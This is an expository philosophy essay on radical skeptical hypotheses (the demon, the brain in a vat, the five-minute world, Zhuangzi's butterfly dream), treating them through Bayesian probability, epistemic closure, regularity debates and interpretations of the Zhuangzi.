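# Possible but Improbable: Radical Skeptical Hypotheses and Why Science Sets Them Aside

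## Skeptical hypotheses, and what possible and probable mean

If a skeptical hypothesis were true, experience would seem just as it does, but most beliefs in some broad area would be false. Philosophers have discussed such hypotheses for centuries, mostly to ask how much anyone knows. The rival of every skeptical hypothesis is the real-world hypothesis that experience comes from an external world roughly as it appears. Nearly everyone accepts this hypothesis, though no proof of it has won general agreement.

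The best-known examples come from the French philosopher René Descartes. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he recalled how often he had dreamed of sitting dressed by the fire while he lay undressed in bed, and he could find no certain way to tell waking from sleep. The possibility that he was dreaming did not cast doubt on all his beliefs, since two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep. Descartes then went further and supposed that a powerful, malignant demon was set on deceiving him and had produced the sky, the earth, colors, sounds and even his own hands as illusions.

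The brain in a vat is a modern counterpart to the demon hypothesis. In this scenario, scientists keep a bodiless brain alive in a tank of nutrients, and computers feed it the experiences of an ordinary human life. In the textbook chapter *Skepticism*, Massey credits the American philosopher Gilbert Harman with introducing the scenario in 1973 and Hilary Putnam with popularizing it.

Bertrand Russell imagined that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with old newspapers and people who "remember" decades that never happened. Events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now or later could disprove this. Russell did not take the hypothesis seriously, but used it to make the point that a memory occurs in the present and could be just as it is even if there had been no past.

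These scenarios differ in how many of our beliefs they would make false. Someone in a five-minute-old world is right about the table in front of them but wrong about where it came from, while the demon's victim is wrong about the table too. In every case, any evidence against the scenario turns out to be part of it. Massey gives the example of a person who objects that life cannot be a dream because pain wakes sleepers. The person learned this from experience, so they may have dreamed it too. Carbon dating cannot refute the five-minute world either, because old bones would have come into existence with their carbon already decayed. The same feature appears in a much older Chinese puzzle, in which Zhuangzi wonders whether he is a butterfly dreaming of being a man.

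It is easy to confuse whether anyone can rigorously exclude a skeptical scenario with how probable it is given the evidence. Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) insist on this distinction in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, a paper about a skeptical hypothesis drawn from physics. No rigorous argument excludes elves who hide very well, or little red dragons on the dark side of the moon, but nobody concludes from this that either is likely.

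Descartes also distinguished the possible from the probable, though readers of the demon passage often miss this. Even after raising his doubts, he described his ordinary opinions as "still highly probable" and more reasonable to believe than to deny. He set them aside because he was looking for certainty, and any ground for doubt was enough to rule them out. He commented once on how likely deception is, saying that the less powerful the cause of his existence, the more likely it is that he is so imperfect as to be always deceived. He did not estimate that likelihood, and his method did not require him to.

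### Two senses of "possible"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the epistemology of modality defines a claim as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. Less formally, anything that someone can describe without contradiction is logically possible, however unlikely it is. The demon and the elves are logically possible in this sense, but a married bachelor is not.

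In everyday speech, however, "possible" usually means "possible for all I know," which philosophers call epistemic possibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example of a speaker who says that perhaps her grandmother is in Venezuela. Her remark is about what she knows, so a cousin who has just heard that the trip is off could not truthfully say the same thing.

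Neither kind of possibility implies the other. As far as most people know before doing the calculation, 1,003 may be a prime number, but it is 17 times 59 and could not have been prime. Conversely, the idea that human beings never existed involves no contradiction, but everyone has information that rules it out.

So granting that a skeptical hypothesis is logically possible concedes little. Whether it is possible for all anyone knows is much harder to settle, because the answer depends on what counts as a person's information. If that information includes the fact that they have hands, it rules out their being a bodiless brain, but if it includes only how things look and feel, it doesn't. Skeptics count only how things look and feel, and their opponents ask why anyone should accept that restriction.

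An event with a probability of zero can still be possible. Sober (2015), in *The probabilistic turn*, points out that if someone tossed a fair coin infinitely many times, the probability of getting heads every time would be zero. Every other particular sequence would also have a probability of zero, yet some sequence would have to come up.

### Probability as support

In a good deductive argument the premises guarantee the conclusion, but evidence rarely guarantees the conclusions we draw from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats probability as a measure, from 0 to 1, of how strongly premises support a conclusion. Premises that entail a conclusion support it to degree 1. P(H | E) stands for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E.

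The prior probability (or prior) of a hypothesis H, written P(H), is its probability before we take the evidence E into account. Its posterior probability, P(H | E), is its probability after we do. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

"Likelihood" can mislead, because in ordinary English a likely hypothesis is a probable one, whereas the technical term refers to how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Sober gives the example of someone who hears a noise from the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, we would expect a noise, so the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood, but it is still very improbable. Mortality figures show a similar difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were at least 75 years old, but only about 8%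 of Americans that old died that year.

Bayes' theorem connects the two directions. The probability that H and E are both true equals P(H | E) × P(E), and it also equals P(E | H) × P(H). Setting the products equal and dividing by P(E) gives:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The term P(E), the probability of the evidence whichever hypothesis is true, is often very hard to estimate. It drops out when the theorem compares two competing hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

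P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = ( P(H₁) / P(H₂) ) × ( P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) )

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, posterior odds equal prior odds times the ratio of likelihoods. (Odds are a ratio of probabilities, so a horse with 7-to-5 odds of winning has 7 chances in 12.) Evidence changes the odds only through the ratio of likelihoods.

Sober gives the example of Susan, who takes a tuberculosis test. Her prior probability of having the disease is one in a thousand, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. The test comes out positive for 96% of people who have tuberculosis and 2% of people who do not. When Susan tests positive, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 / 0.02, or 48, so the posterior odds are 48 to 999, and the probability that she has tuberculosis is about 4.6%.

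The figure is much lower than most people expect because false positives far outnumber true ones. Among 100,000 people in Susan's position, 100 have tuberculosis, and 96 of those test positive. The other 99,900 don't have it, but 1,998 of them also test positive.

If Susan tests positive again, her odds are multiplied by 48 again, provided the errors in the two tests are independent. The odds are then 2,304 to 999, a probability of about 70%. A third positive result raises the probability above 99%. A very improbable hypothesis can become nearly certain if the evidence keeps favoring it.

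### When the likelihoods are equal

Suppose instead that a factory fault makes the test come out positive 96% of the time for everybody, sick or well. The ratio of likelihoods is now 0.96 / 0.96, which is 1, so the odds after a positive result stay at 1 to 999. Susan would learn nothing about her lungs from this test, even if she took it many times.

With a skeptical hypothesis, all experience is like the faulty test. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that a demon gives Susan exactly the experiences that a real world would have given her, and let H₂ be the real-world hypothesis. Whatever she sees or feels is equally probable on H₁ and H₂. The ratio of likelihoods is always 1, so her experience never changes the odds between the demon and the real world. In *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji, Schupbach (2018) reports that Shogenji puts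 this equality at the center of the skeptical problem.

Rovelli and Wolpert call a hypothesis data-independent if no data could either confirm or refute it, so its probability always stays at its prior. The demon hypothesis is data-independent in this sense. Many rival scientific theories also fit the same evidence for a while, but new data can decide between them. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both accounted for a great deal, but Einstein's implied that the sun bends starlight passing close to it by 1.75 arcseconds, and Newton's implied half that at most. Two expeditions photographed an eclipse in 1919 and measured 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds.

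When two hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the evidence leaves the odds between them unchanged. It leaves the probability of each one unchanged only if there are no other hypotheses. If there is a third, on which experience would be a meaningless jumble, then orderly experience raises the probability of both the real world and the demon. A skeptic can therefore agree that there is a mass of evidence for the real world, but object that it supports the demon hypothesis equally well.

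The equality also depends on how the hypothesis is worded. A demon who wanted to deceive Susan could do it in countless ways, most of which would look nothing like a normal day. To make the likelihoods equal, philosophers stipulate that the demon gives her exactly the experiences a real world would. Anyone can do this for any body of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic notes that it is easy to invent a hypothesis that entails everything observed so far and therefore has a likelihood of 1. Most such hypotheses are "laughably implausible," but their likelihoods don't reflect this, so within this logic only a low prior can count against them.

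### What could still count against them

Philosophers disagree about what a prior is. In the tradition of John Maynard Keynes, Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, a prior measures objective support, meaning how plausible a hypothesis is regardless of who is judging, based on, for example, its simplicity or whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism. In the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, it measures one person's confidence. The formulas are the same either way, and in most of science the disagreement matters little because the evidence outweighs differences between priors. If one doctor starts with odds of 1 to 999 that Susan has tuberculosis and another starts with 1 to 9, three positive results from the working test leave the first 99.1% sure and the second 99.99% sure.

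If the same doctors use the faulty test, their odds will always stay 111 times apart. Disagreements about the demon are all of this second kind. If a prior is only personal confidence, someone who starts out thinking the demon is likely, and whose other opinions are consistent with that one, has made no mistake that experience could correct. If a prior is objective support, this person may have been wrong from the start, but someone has to explain why. Doctors can get Susan's prior from the rate of tuberculosis where she lives, but there is no population of worlds in which to count demons, so the explanation can't come from frequencies.

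That leaves two grounds on which someone might reasonably ignore a skeptical hypothesis. The first is that the demon was improbable to begin with and, since experience never changes the odds, remains improbable. Setting its prior probability at zero would be a crude way to get this result, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens. Sober reports that Bayesians, who assign probabilities to hypotheses, advise great caution about zero priors for that reason. A small prior above zero needs a defense that does not rely on what experience has taught us about demons.

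Shogenji, in Schupbach's account, adds that a favorable ratio may not be enough. The skeptic can recommend staying uncommitted between the real world and the demon without claiming that the demon is as probable as the real world, and "either the real world or the demon" is always at least as probable as "the real world" alone. One reply is that both of these claims may be probable enough to believe, but Shogenji rejects it because a rule of believing whatever is probable enough indirectly allows bad conclusions.

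The other proposed ground for accepting the real-world hypothesis is that it would explain people's experience better than its rivals would. Shogenji makes the related point that a skeptical hypothesis is more complex, because it has to include both a description of the apparent world and an account of how the deception works, whereas a real world produces the experience of itself.

This second ground may not be independent of the first. Rovelli and Wolpert hold that all reasoning about a data-independent hypothesis is reasoning about priors. If they are right, explanatory merit can support the real-world hypothesis only by raising its prior, so its defenders must show that the better explanation was more probable before any experience. Defenders who treat explanatory merit as an independent standard avoid that task, but they must say why being a good explanation is a reason to think a hypothesis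 true.

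## What follows when a hypothesis cannot be excluded

The best-known argument for skepticism makes no mention of probability. It starts from the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat and ends with the loss of everyday knowledge:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I can also know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. I cannot know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

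Hands are only an example. The same argument works for trees, other people and almost everything else outside the mind.

My senses cannot show me that I am not in a vat, because any evidence from them would itself be part of the scenario. In *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Briesen (2008) argues that pure reasoning cannot show me this either, because the question is where in the world I am, and I would have to look to find out. Briesen treats the argument as a paradox, in which plausible premises lead to an absurd conclusion. He has no doubt that he knows he is sitting in his chair and that his mother's name is Ursula.

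The premise that I know I have hands only if I know I am not a brain in a vat rests on a principle called epistemic closure. If someone knows one thing and believes another because it follows from the first, they know the second too. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, gives the example of a department meeting that needs ten members for a quorum. Someone who counts twelve people in the room and therefore concludes that there is a quorum knows that there is one. If closure were false, it would be hard to say when deduction extends anyone's knowledge.

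The philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out in *Epistemic Operators* (1970) that skeptics and some of their firmest opponents both rely on closure. G. E. Moore would reason that he knows this is a tomato, so he knows it is not a clever imitation. The skeptic starts from the claim that nobody knows it is not a clever imitation and concludes that nobody knows it is a tomato. Closure alone doesn't settle which way to argue.

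### Giving up closure

Dretske's own response was to reject the principle. Suppose you see striped animals in a zoo pen marked "Zebras". Most people would say you know they are zebras. If they are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised, but it is much less clear that you know this. You haven't asked the zoo or examined the animals closely, and disguised mules would look just the same. Dretske concludes that you know they are zebras but do not know that they are not disguised mules.

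Dretske supports this with an analogy. Brenda skipped dessert because she was full. If she didn't order dessert, then she didn't order some and throw it at the waiter, but her being full does not explain why she didn't do that. An explanation only has to deal with what might really have happened in the circumstances, and Dretske thinks knowledge works the same way. On a normal day at the zoo, disguised mules are not a relevant alternative. He admits that arguing by analogy is weak and that he cannot say very precisely what makes an alternative relevant.

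Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, reached a similar result in 1981. He argued that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false, a condition now known as sensitivity. Your belief that you have hands meets this condition, because if you had no hands, you would probably have lost them in an accident and noticed. Your belief that you are not a brain in a vat does not meet it, because you would still believe this if you were one. On Nozick's theory, you therefore know that you have hands, but you do not know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.

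That sounds terrible aloud, and critics call such statements "abominable conjunctions." There is also a logical difficulty. Let H stand for "I have hands" and V for "I am a handless brain in a vat." Since H implies not-V, "H" and "H and not-V" are logically equivalent, so anyone who knows H should be able to know "H and not-V." Anyone who knows a conjunction surely knows each half, and so knows not-V. To avoid this result, an opponent of closure has to deny one of these two small steps. According to Alspector-Kelly, Dretske accepted both. Nozick denied that knowing a conjunction means knowing each half, but he accepted that someone who knows H can infer and know "H or not-V," which is logically equivalent to not-V, so he faced the same problem. Alspector-Kelly concludes that both theories are inconsistent as originally stated.

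An opponent of closure can reply that, just as obviously, nobody can find out they are not in a vat by looking at their hands. Both sides appeal to what seems obvious, and ordinary usage does not settle the matter. Turri's *An Open and Shut Case* (2015) reports five studies in which people's ordinary judgments about knowledge were ambivalent about closure.

Many philosophers keep closure and maintain that we do know we are not in vats. They often defend this by replacing sensitivity with safety, on which a belief can be knowledge only if it would not easily have been false. Given present technology, I could not easily have been a brain in a vat, so my belief that I am not one is safe. But this belief would be equally safe if I had got it from an astrologer. The defense also assumes that being in a vat is a remote possibility, which a skeptic will not grant.

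### Two standards for knowledge

Infallibilists hold that knowing something requires excluding every possibility of error. If they are right, the skeptic hardly needs closure. My experience is compatible with my being in a vat, so a possibility of error remains, and I do not know that I have hands. The improbability of the vat makes no difference, because even a chance of one in a trillion is a possibility of error.

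But infallibilism is so demanding that a skeptic can deny we have knowledge without mentioning a brain in a vat. If I read in the newspaper that my team won, by its standard I do not know that they won, because there could have been a misprint. Someone who uses "know" this way can truthfully say that we know almost nothing about the world, but they have not said how well supported our beliefs are.

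Fallibilists hold that we can know things on grounds that do not guarantee them. On this view, I can know that I have hands even though my experience is logically compatible with my having none. A skeptic who accepts fallibilism therefore needs a further premise about how strong my grounds are.

Suppose, for example, that knowledge requires a true belief with a probability of at least 99%. If I have hands (H), then I am not a handless brain in a vat (not-V), so not-V is at least as probable as H. If H is probable enough for knowledge, then not-V is too. To show that not-V is not probable enough, the skeptic would have to argue that the probability of V is more than 1%, which does not follow from V being possible.

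Dretske granted that disguised mules are not very plausible, given what we know about people and zoos, but he said that plausibility was not the question. For a fallibilist, it may be. Suppose that before you look into the pen, the probability that it holds a zebra is 90%, the probability that it holds a disguised mule is one in 10,000, and the rest belongs to animals that look nothing like zebras. Seeing a striped animal rules out those other animals, which raises the probability of a zebra to 99.99% and the probability of a disguised mule to one in 9,001. Your evidence slightly favors the disguise, but you are still almost certainly looking at a zebra.

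Background knowledge about zoos keeps the disguised mule improbable. The skeptic rules out using background knowledge against the vat hypothesis, since the computer could have supplied that knowledge too. This is why the prior probability of the vat matters so much, and why the skeptic cannot simply assume that it is high.

Many philosophers deny that a high probability is enough for knowledge, since someone with one ticket in a huge lottery does not seem to know that it will lose. A skeptic who agrees can appeal to a principle of underdetermination. Baumann (2019), in *Brains in Vats?*, formulates it as the principle that you do not know something if your epistemic position with respect to it is no better than your position with respect to some incompatible claim. If the vat and the real world make my experience equally likely (which Michael Huemer disputes on probabilistic grounds), my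 experience does not change the odds between them. But if the initial odds were a billion to one against the vat, it is strange to say that my position is no better with respect to the real world. To conclude that my position is the same for both, the skeptic has to make a claim about priors or explain why they should not count.

Baumann thinks the principle is doubtful anyway. He asks whether I really have to know that I am not talking to your identical twin in order to know that I am talking to you.

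Another possible demand is that before I rely on any evidence, I must already have grounds for rejecting each possibility of error that the evidence leaves open. Alspector-Kelly argues that this requirement leads back to infallibilism. If my grounds for rejecting the disguised mule are fallible, I need further grounds for rejecting the possibility that they have misled me, and so on. The series can stop only at infallible grounds, and we have hardly any of those. A fallibilist should therefore reject the initial demand.

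### Whether the vat does any work

Philosophers can take skepticism seriously without believing that the vat hypothesis is likely. In *Live Skeptical Hypotheses*, Frances separates three claims. The first is that it is plausible that I must be able to neutralize hypotheses like the vat, to some significant degree, to know that I have hands. The second is that it is plausible that I can't neutralize them. The third is that the vat hypothesis is itself plausible or probably true. Frances says that accepting the first two is enough to take skepticism seriously, and that philosophers who accept them never accept the third. This seems right as a description of philosophers, and it means that their serious discussion of the vat is no evidence that anyone is in one.

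Frances has some sympathy for students who find this attitude strange, because they don't see why a hypothesis should threaten anything if there is no real chance that it is true. He contrasts it with a hypothesis that would worry them. In his example, Jo learned as a child that a meteorite killed the dinosaurs. At university she discovers that experts are divided, and that many eminent scientists have decent evidence for supervolcanoes or a solar flare instead. She keeps her belief, and it happens to be true, but Frances thinks she no longer knows it because she is aware of respectable rival hypotheses that she cannot rule out.

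If mad scientists ruled the world and thousands of people were disappearing at night into enormous laboratories, it would be reasonable to wonder whether one had been taken and put in a vat. No such laboratories exist, so the threat remains academic. Frances argues that other radical hypotheses deserve to be taken seriously in a way that the vat does not. One is that no ordinary physical object has a color, which he describes as practically the dominant view among color scientists. He uses this to argue that many well-informed people do not know that fire engines are red, even if fire engines *are* red. One can dispute that conclusion, but the argument relies on expert opinion and the evidence behind it, which is much more than a possibility.

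Baumann goes further and argues that the vat is useless to the skeptic. He removes one feature of the story at a time and asks whether the skeptical argument is any weaker without it. The operation is unnecessary, because the brain could always have been in the vat. The missing body is unnecessary too. A brain with hands would be right about having hands but no better informed about the room around it, and if we can give it hands, we can give it a whole body. The wires don't matter either. A well-informed and kindly scientist could use them to give the brain true beliefs about the trees outside through a very reliable process, and Baumann sees no reason to deny that the brain would then know about the trees.

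All that remains is the possibility that our beliefs are false or unreliable, which Baumann points out is very ordinary. To argue for skepticism from this possibility, a skeptic must show that we cannot establish that any of our beliefs are true or reliable, and Baumann finds no such argument that does not depend on a contentious theory of knowledge.

Baumann also replies directly to the claim that I can't know I am not a handless brain in a vat. He grants that he cannot know he is not a brain in a vat. But "I am handless and I am a brain in a vat" is a conjunction, and he can know it is false by knowing he has hands. He compares it with "2 + 2 does not equal 4, and Goldbach's conjecture is false." (Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.) We can know this conjunction is false because we know that 2 + 2 = 4, even if we know nothing about Goldbach's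 conjecture.

The comparison is less close than Baumann suggests. Being a handless brain in a vat would explain why I seem to have hands, but the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture would not explain why 2 + 2 seems to equal 4. The vat story includes both an error and an explanation of the misleading evidence, and Baumann leaves out the explanation when he reduces the story to the bare possibility of being wrong. He is more convincing when he says that the skeptic needs to give an argument, since describing a case in which my evidence misleads me does not show that it actually does.

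### Whether I could be a lifelong brain in a vat

So far, both sides have assumed that the scenario is possible and that it would make most of my beliefs false. Hilary Putnam questioned the first assumption. He argued that what a word refers to depends partly on what its users have had causal contact with, not only on what goes on in their heads. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has never had the right kind of contact with a tiger. When it thinks "tiger," it refers at most to whatever in the computer produces its tiger experiences.

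This suggests a short argument:

1. The word "tiger," as a lifelong brain in a vat uses it, does not refer to tigers.
2. My word "tiger" refers to tigers.
3. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

An obvious objection is that I can be sure my word "tiger" refers to tigers only if I am sure there are tigers, which is one of the things in dispute. Briesen reports an improved version of the argument, by the philosopher Olaf Müller, that uses the word "brain" instead. If there are no brains, I am not a brain in a vat. If there are brains, my word "brain" refers to them, whatever they turn out to be, while the same word used by a lifelong brain in a vat would not. So in either case I am not a brain in a vat.

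According to Briesen, a brain in a vat could go through the same argument and its conclusion would still be true, because its words mean something different from ours. Its word "brain" would refer to something in the computer's program, and it would be right to deny that it is such a thing.

If Putnam is right, nobody can think "I am a lifelong brain in a vat" and be correct. This does not make the scenario contradictory. Nobody can think "I do not exist" and be correct either, but any of us might never have existed. A skeptic can also change the story so that Putnam's argument no longer applies. Suppose that aliens put my brain in a vat five minutes ago and then destroyed the earth. I learned the words "brain" and "tiger" in the usual way, so they still refer to brains and tigers, and my belief that there is a tiger in front of me would be false.

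But the new scenario threatens fewer beliefs. Briesen's example is the belief that a keeper petted the tiger at the Berlin Zoo last week. That belief could still be true if I entered the vat five minutes ago, so the skeptic cannot use this scenario and closure to show that I do not know it.

The philosopher David Chalmers challenges the other assumption, that a lifelong brain in a vat would have mostly false beliefs. He argues that if I have always lived in a simulation, then I do have hands, and they are made of bits. He relies on structuralism, the view that something is a hand or an electron because of its place in a pattern of causes and effects. A good enough simulation has the same pattern. If I discovered that I was in one, I would therefore learn something surprising about what my hands are made of but could still believe I had them, much as people still believed in tables after learning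 that solid tables are mostly empty space.

On this view, the hypothesis that I have always been a brain in a vat is not a skeptical one. Being in a lifelong vat would not imply that I have no hands, so the skeptic cannot use closure to argue that I must rule out the vat to know that I have hands. If the skeptic specifies a *handless* brain in a vat, Chalmers can reply that I know I am not one, because I have hands, even if they are digital.

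The controversial part of Chalmers's argument is its structuralism. If a hand has to take up space the way mine seems to, and not just play the right role in a computation, then a simulated hand isn't a hand, just as a simulated storm isn't wet. The argument also works best for a complete simulation that has lasted all my life. If I entered the vat five minutes ago, my word "hand" still refers to the kind of hand I grew up with, and I no longer have any. The people I meet might also lack minds, which would make many of my beliefs about them false whatever their bodies are made of.

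Neither Putnam nor Chalmers can rule out every version of the skeptical hypothesis, and the versions that survive both their arguments are still possible. The next question is whether being possible gives a hypothesis any particular probability.

### Possible events with probability zero

A hypothesis can be possible and still have a probability of zero, at least on the standard mathematical theory. The usual example is Sober's fair coin that lands heads forever. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/2 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 1 in 1,024. For twenty heads it is about 1 in a million, and for a hundred it is about 1 in 10³⁰. A coin that lands heads forever also lands heads on the first ten tosses, the first hundred, and so on, so the probability of this happening can't be greater than the probability of any finite run of heads, however long. Zero is the only non-negative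 real number that small.

Some philosophers hold that every possibility must have a probability above zero, a requirement called regularity. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, describes it as a bridge between possibility and probability, and it has different versions for different kinds of possibility. If it applies to everything that is logically possible, we all have to give Descartes's demon some positive probability, but if it applies only to what is possible for all a person knows, someone whose information includes the fact that there is no demon does not have to.

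Regularity is appealing because, as Thong (2023) notes in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, rational people seem to be more confident of anything possible than of something impossible. Another argument for it comes from betting. If I give the endless run of heads a probability of zero, I should see no harm in a bet on which I lose my house if it happens and win nothing if it doesn't.

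If probabilities are real numbers, some sets of possibilities are too large for every member to have a positive probability. Of any set of outcomes that exclude one another, at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a probability of 1/100 or more, and so on, so we could put all the outcomes with a positive probability into a numbered list. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list, even an infinite one, can contain all the endless sequences of heads and tails. Most of these sequences must therefore have a probability of zero.

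One response is to let probabilities take hyperreal values, which include infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The endless run of heads could then have an infinitesimal probability. *Cardinality Arguments* (Hofweber, 2014) discusses the objection that this only postpones the problem, because there would be too few of the new numbers for a still larger set of possibilities. Hofweber, who defends regularity, thinks we can choose the number system to suit the possibilities instead of fixing it in advance.

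Timothy Williamson has a more direct objection. Let p be the probability that the coin lands heads on every toss, and let q be the probability that it lands heads on every toss from the second onward. The first toss has a one-half chance of heads and does not affect the others, so p = q/2. But the tosses from the second onward are themselves an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, so q should equal p. That gives p = p/2, so p = 0. A positive infinitesimal cannot satisfy this equation, because half of it is smaller than the whole.

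Colin Howson denied that p and q have to be equal. Only one sequence has heads on every toss, but two sequences have heads on every toss from the second onward, because the first toss could be heads or tails. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, then q is twice p, and there is no contradiction. In *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019), Howson argued that a version of the argument that does not assume the two events have the same structure also fails.

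Hájek also objects to regularity on the grounds that some events may have no probability at all, not even zero. His argument depends on the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory, but Pruss, in *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox*, shows that defenders of regularity cannot avoid the objection by rejecting the axiom altogether. If anything like regular probabilities exist, a weak form of the axiom is true, and it is strong enough to prove that one can cut up a ball and reassemble the pieces into two balls, each the same size as the original.

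In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran thinks the turn to hyperreals was a mistake from the start. We can assign probability zero to both the endless run of heads and a contradiction without treating them as the same, because the rest of the mathematics still distinguishes a possible outcome from a contradiction, which includes no outcomes. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (2022) defends a more modest principle, that we should be more confident of what is possible for all we know than of what isn't. This principle gives a ranking but doesn't specify how much more confident we should be.

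The dispute may matter little for science. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) observes that infinite sequences of coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and argues that scientists can choose ordinary probabilities that are regular enough for the cases that do.

Whether regularity is true also matters little for skeptical hypotheses. If it is true and applies to all of them, each has a probability above zero, and the real-world hypothesis has a probability below 1. That is all an infallibilist needs, but a fallibilist also needs to know how far above zero the probability is, and there is no minimum that every possibility must reach. The world might have begun five minutes ago, or six, or seven, and so on without end. Nobody can rigorously exclude any of these hypotheses, and no two of them can both be true. If each had a probability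 of at least one in a million, the first million and one would have a total probability greater than 1, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to any other minimum above zero, so all but a limited number of these hypotheses must be less probable than that minimum, though they are as hard to exclude as the rest.

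## The butterfly dream in the Zhuangzi

The *Zhuangzi* is a Chinese philosophical book named after Zhuang Zhou, also called Zhuangzi ("Master Zhuang"), who lived in the late fourth century BCE. The scholar Guo Xiang (died 312 CE) produced the surviving version by cutting a collection of fifty-two chapters to thirty-three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi*, Guo dated only the first seven, the "Inner Chapters," to Zhuangzi's lifetime, and Zhuangzi's authorship of even those is only a hypothesis. The butterfly dream comes at the end of the second chapter.

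Jordan (2016), in *Zhuāngzǐ*, prints the Chinese text with an English version. A close paraphrase would be:

Zhuang Zhou once dreamed he was a butterfly, fluttering about happily and doing as he pleased. He knew nothing of Zhou. Suddenly he woke, and he was unmistakably Zhou. He did not know whether Zhou had dreamed of being a butterfly or the butterfly was dreaming of being Zhou. There must be some distinction between Zhou and the butterfly, and this is called the transformation of things.

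The story's last sentence, which retellings often omit, makes it hard to read the whole as a confession of confusion. Jordan translates the line about the distinction as "There ought to be a difference," but the Chinese word *bì* is stronger. Burton Watson translates it as "must be" and A. C. Graham as "necessarily." *Am I a Butterfly?* (Barmé, 2024) prints both translations together. Whatever Zhou doesn't know, he is sure that a man and a butterfly are different. The opening line also states as fact that Zhou was the dreamer.

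### What the story is about

Graham read the story skeptically. He thought its point was that the distinction between waking and dreaming is false, since anyone who draws it must then ask which they are doing now. Other parts of the chapter support this reading. The character Wang Ni answers three questions in a row about what he knows with "How would I know that?" Shortly before the butterfly dream, another character describes a "great awakening," in a speech that the University of Hawaii's *Zhuangzi's Butterfly Dream* gives in Watson's translation. He observes that dreamers do not know they are dreaming and may even try to interpret a dream while still in it. Someday, he says, we will wake and know that all this was a great dream. He adds that Confucius and the listener are both dreaming, and that he is dreaming himself when he says so.

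The Stanford entry on Zhuangzi finds a milder skepticism in the book. We have all discovered that one of our earlier views was too narrow, much as we wake and realize we were dreaming, so we should expect to be corrected again. This is a reason to be curious about how others see things, but not to give up what we know. In the butterfly story, a change of view in either direction may feel like waking from an error, just as some adolescents convert to a religion and others leave one.

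Robert Allinson rejects skeptical readings altogether. In *The Butterfly, the Mole and the Sage* (2009), he criticizes an article by Jung Lee, who follows Graham in finding no suggestion that the living could or should wake from their dream. Allinson calls this the "confusion hypothesis" and objects that it makes the story pointless. If waking leaves Zhou as confused as before, Zhuangzi could have written about a mole instead, which cannot compare the sights it imagines with real ones. Allinson also argues that nobody could ask how to tell dreams from reality unless the two differed.

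Allinson himself reads the story as a metaphor for spiritual transformation, a one-way change from ignorance to understanding. A butterfly develops from an ugly worm and never turns back into one. He finds the same theme throughout the Inner Chapters. Allinson (2015) points out in *Of Fish, Butterflies and Birds* that the *Zhuangzi* opens with a fish that becomes an enormous bird, and that Zhuangzi mocks the cicada and the dove for doubting that the bird can make its great journey. He also notes that the great awakening is a promise that we will one day *know* something.

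These passages are good evidence that Zhuangzi did not think all points of view equally good. The butterfly is weaker evidence, because the story has no caterpillar, and when Zhou wakes he goes from butterfly to man, which is the wrong direction if the butterfly represents the higher state. Allinson's reading also works best if the great awakening comes last, so he proposes moving it to the end of the chapter. He reports that Watson considered the rearrangement justifiable, but it still changes the text partly to support an interpretation.

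In a 2005 article, Xiaomei Yang tried to combine an internal reading, in which the dreamer's understanding changes, with an external one, in which things in the world change into one another. Yang prefers the external reading but thinks the two are compatible, because the dreamer may come to understand that everything keeps changing into something else. This fits the closing phrase about the transformation of things. Yang also cites a scene in which a friend asks the dying Master Lai whether he will next become a rat's liver or a fly's leg. The modern editor Zhong Shuhe, whose commentary Barmé translates, likewise reads the transformation of things as describing death.

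In reply, Allinson (2012), in *Snakes and Dragons, Rat’s Liver and Fly’s Leg*, argues that if everything changes into its opposite, the sage's wisdom does too, and the awakening cannot last. Yang's view is open to this objection because Allinson quotes her as including right and wrong among the things that transform. If only bodies changed, the objection would fail, since it would still be true that Master Lai had been a man after he became a rat's liver.

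Ewing Chinn uses the butterfly dream to argue that Zhuangzi was neither a skeptic nor a relativist. Chad Hansen had called him both, on the grounds that Zhuangzi thought our perspective determines what we claim to know. Chinn accepts that Zhuangzi thought this but calls him a "perspectival realist," someone who holds that we always know things from some point of view but that the things we know are still real. The line about the distinction between Zhou and the butterfly fits this reading well, because it asserts that they differ even though neither can say which is the dreamer.

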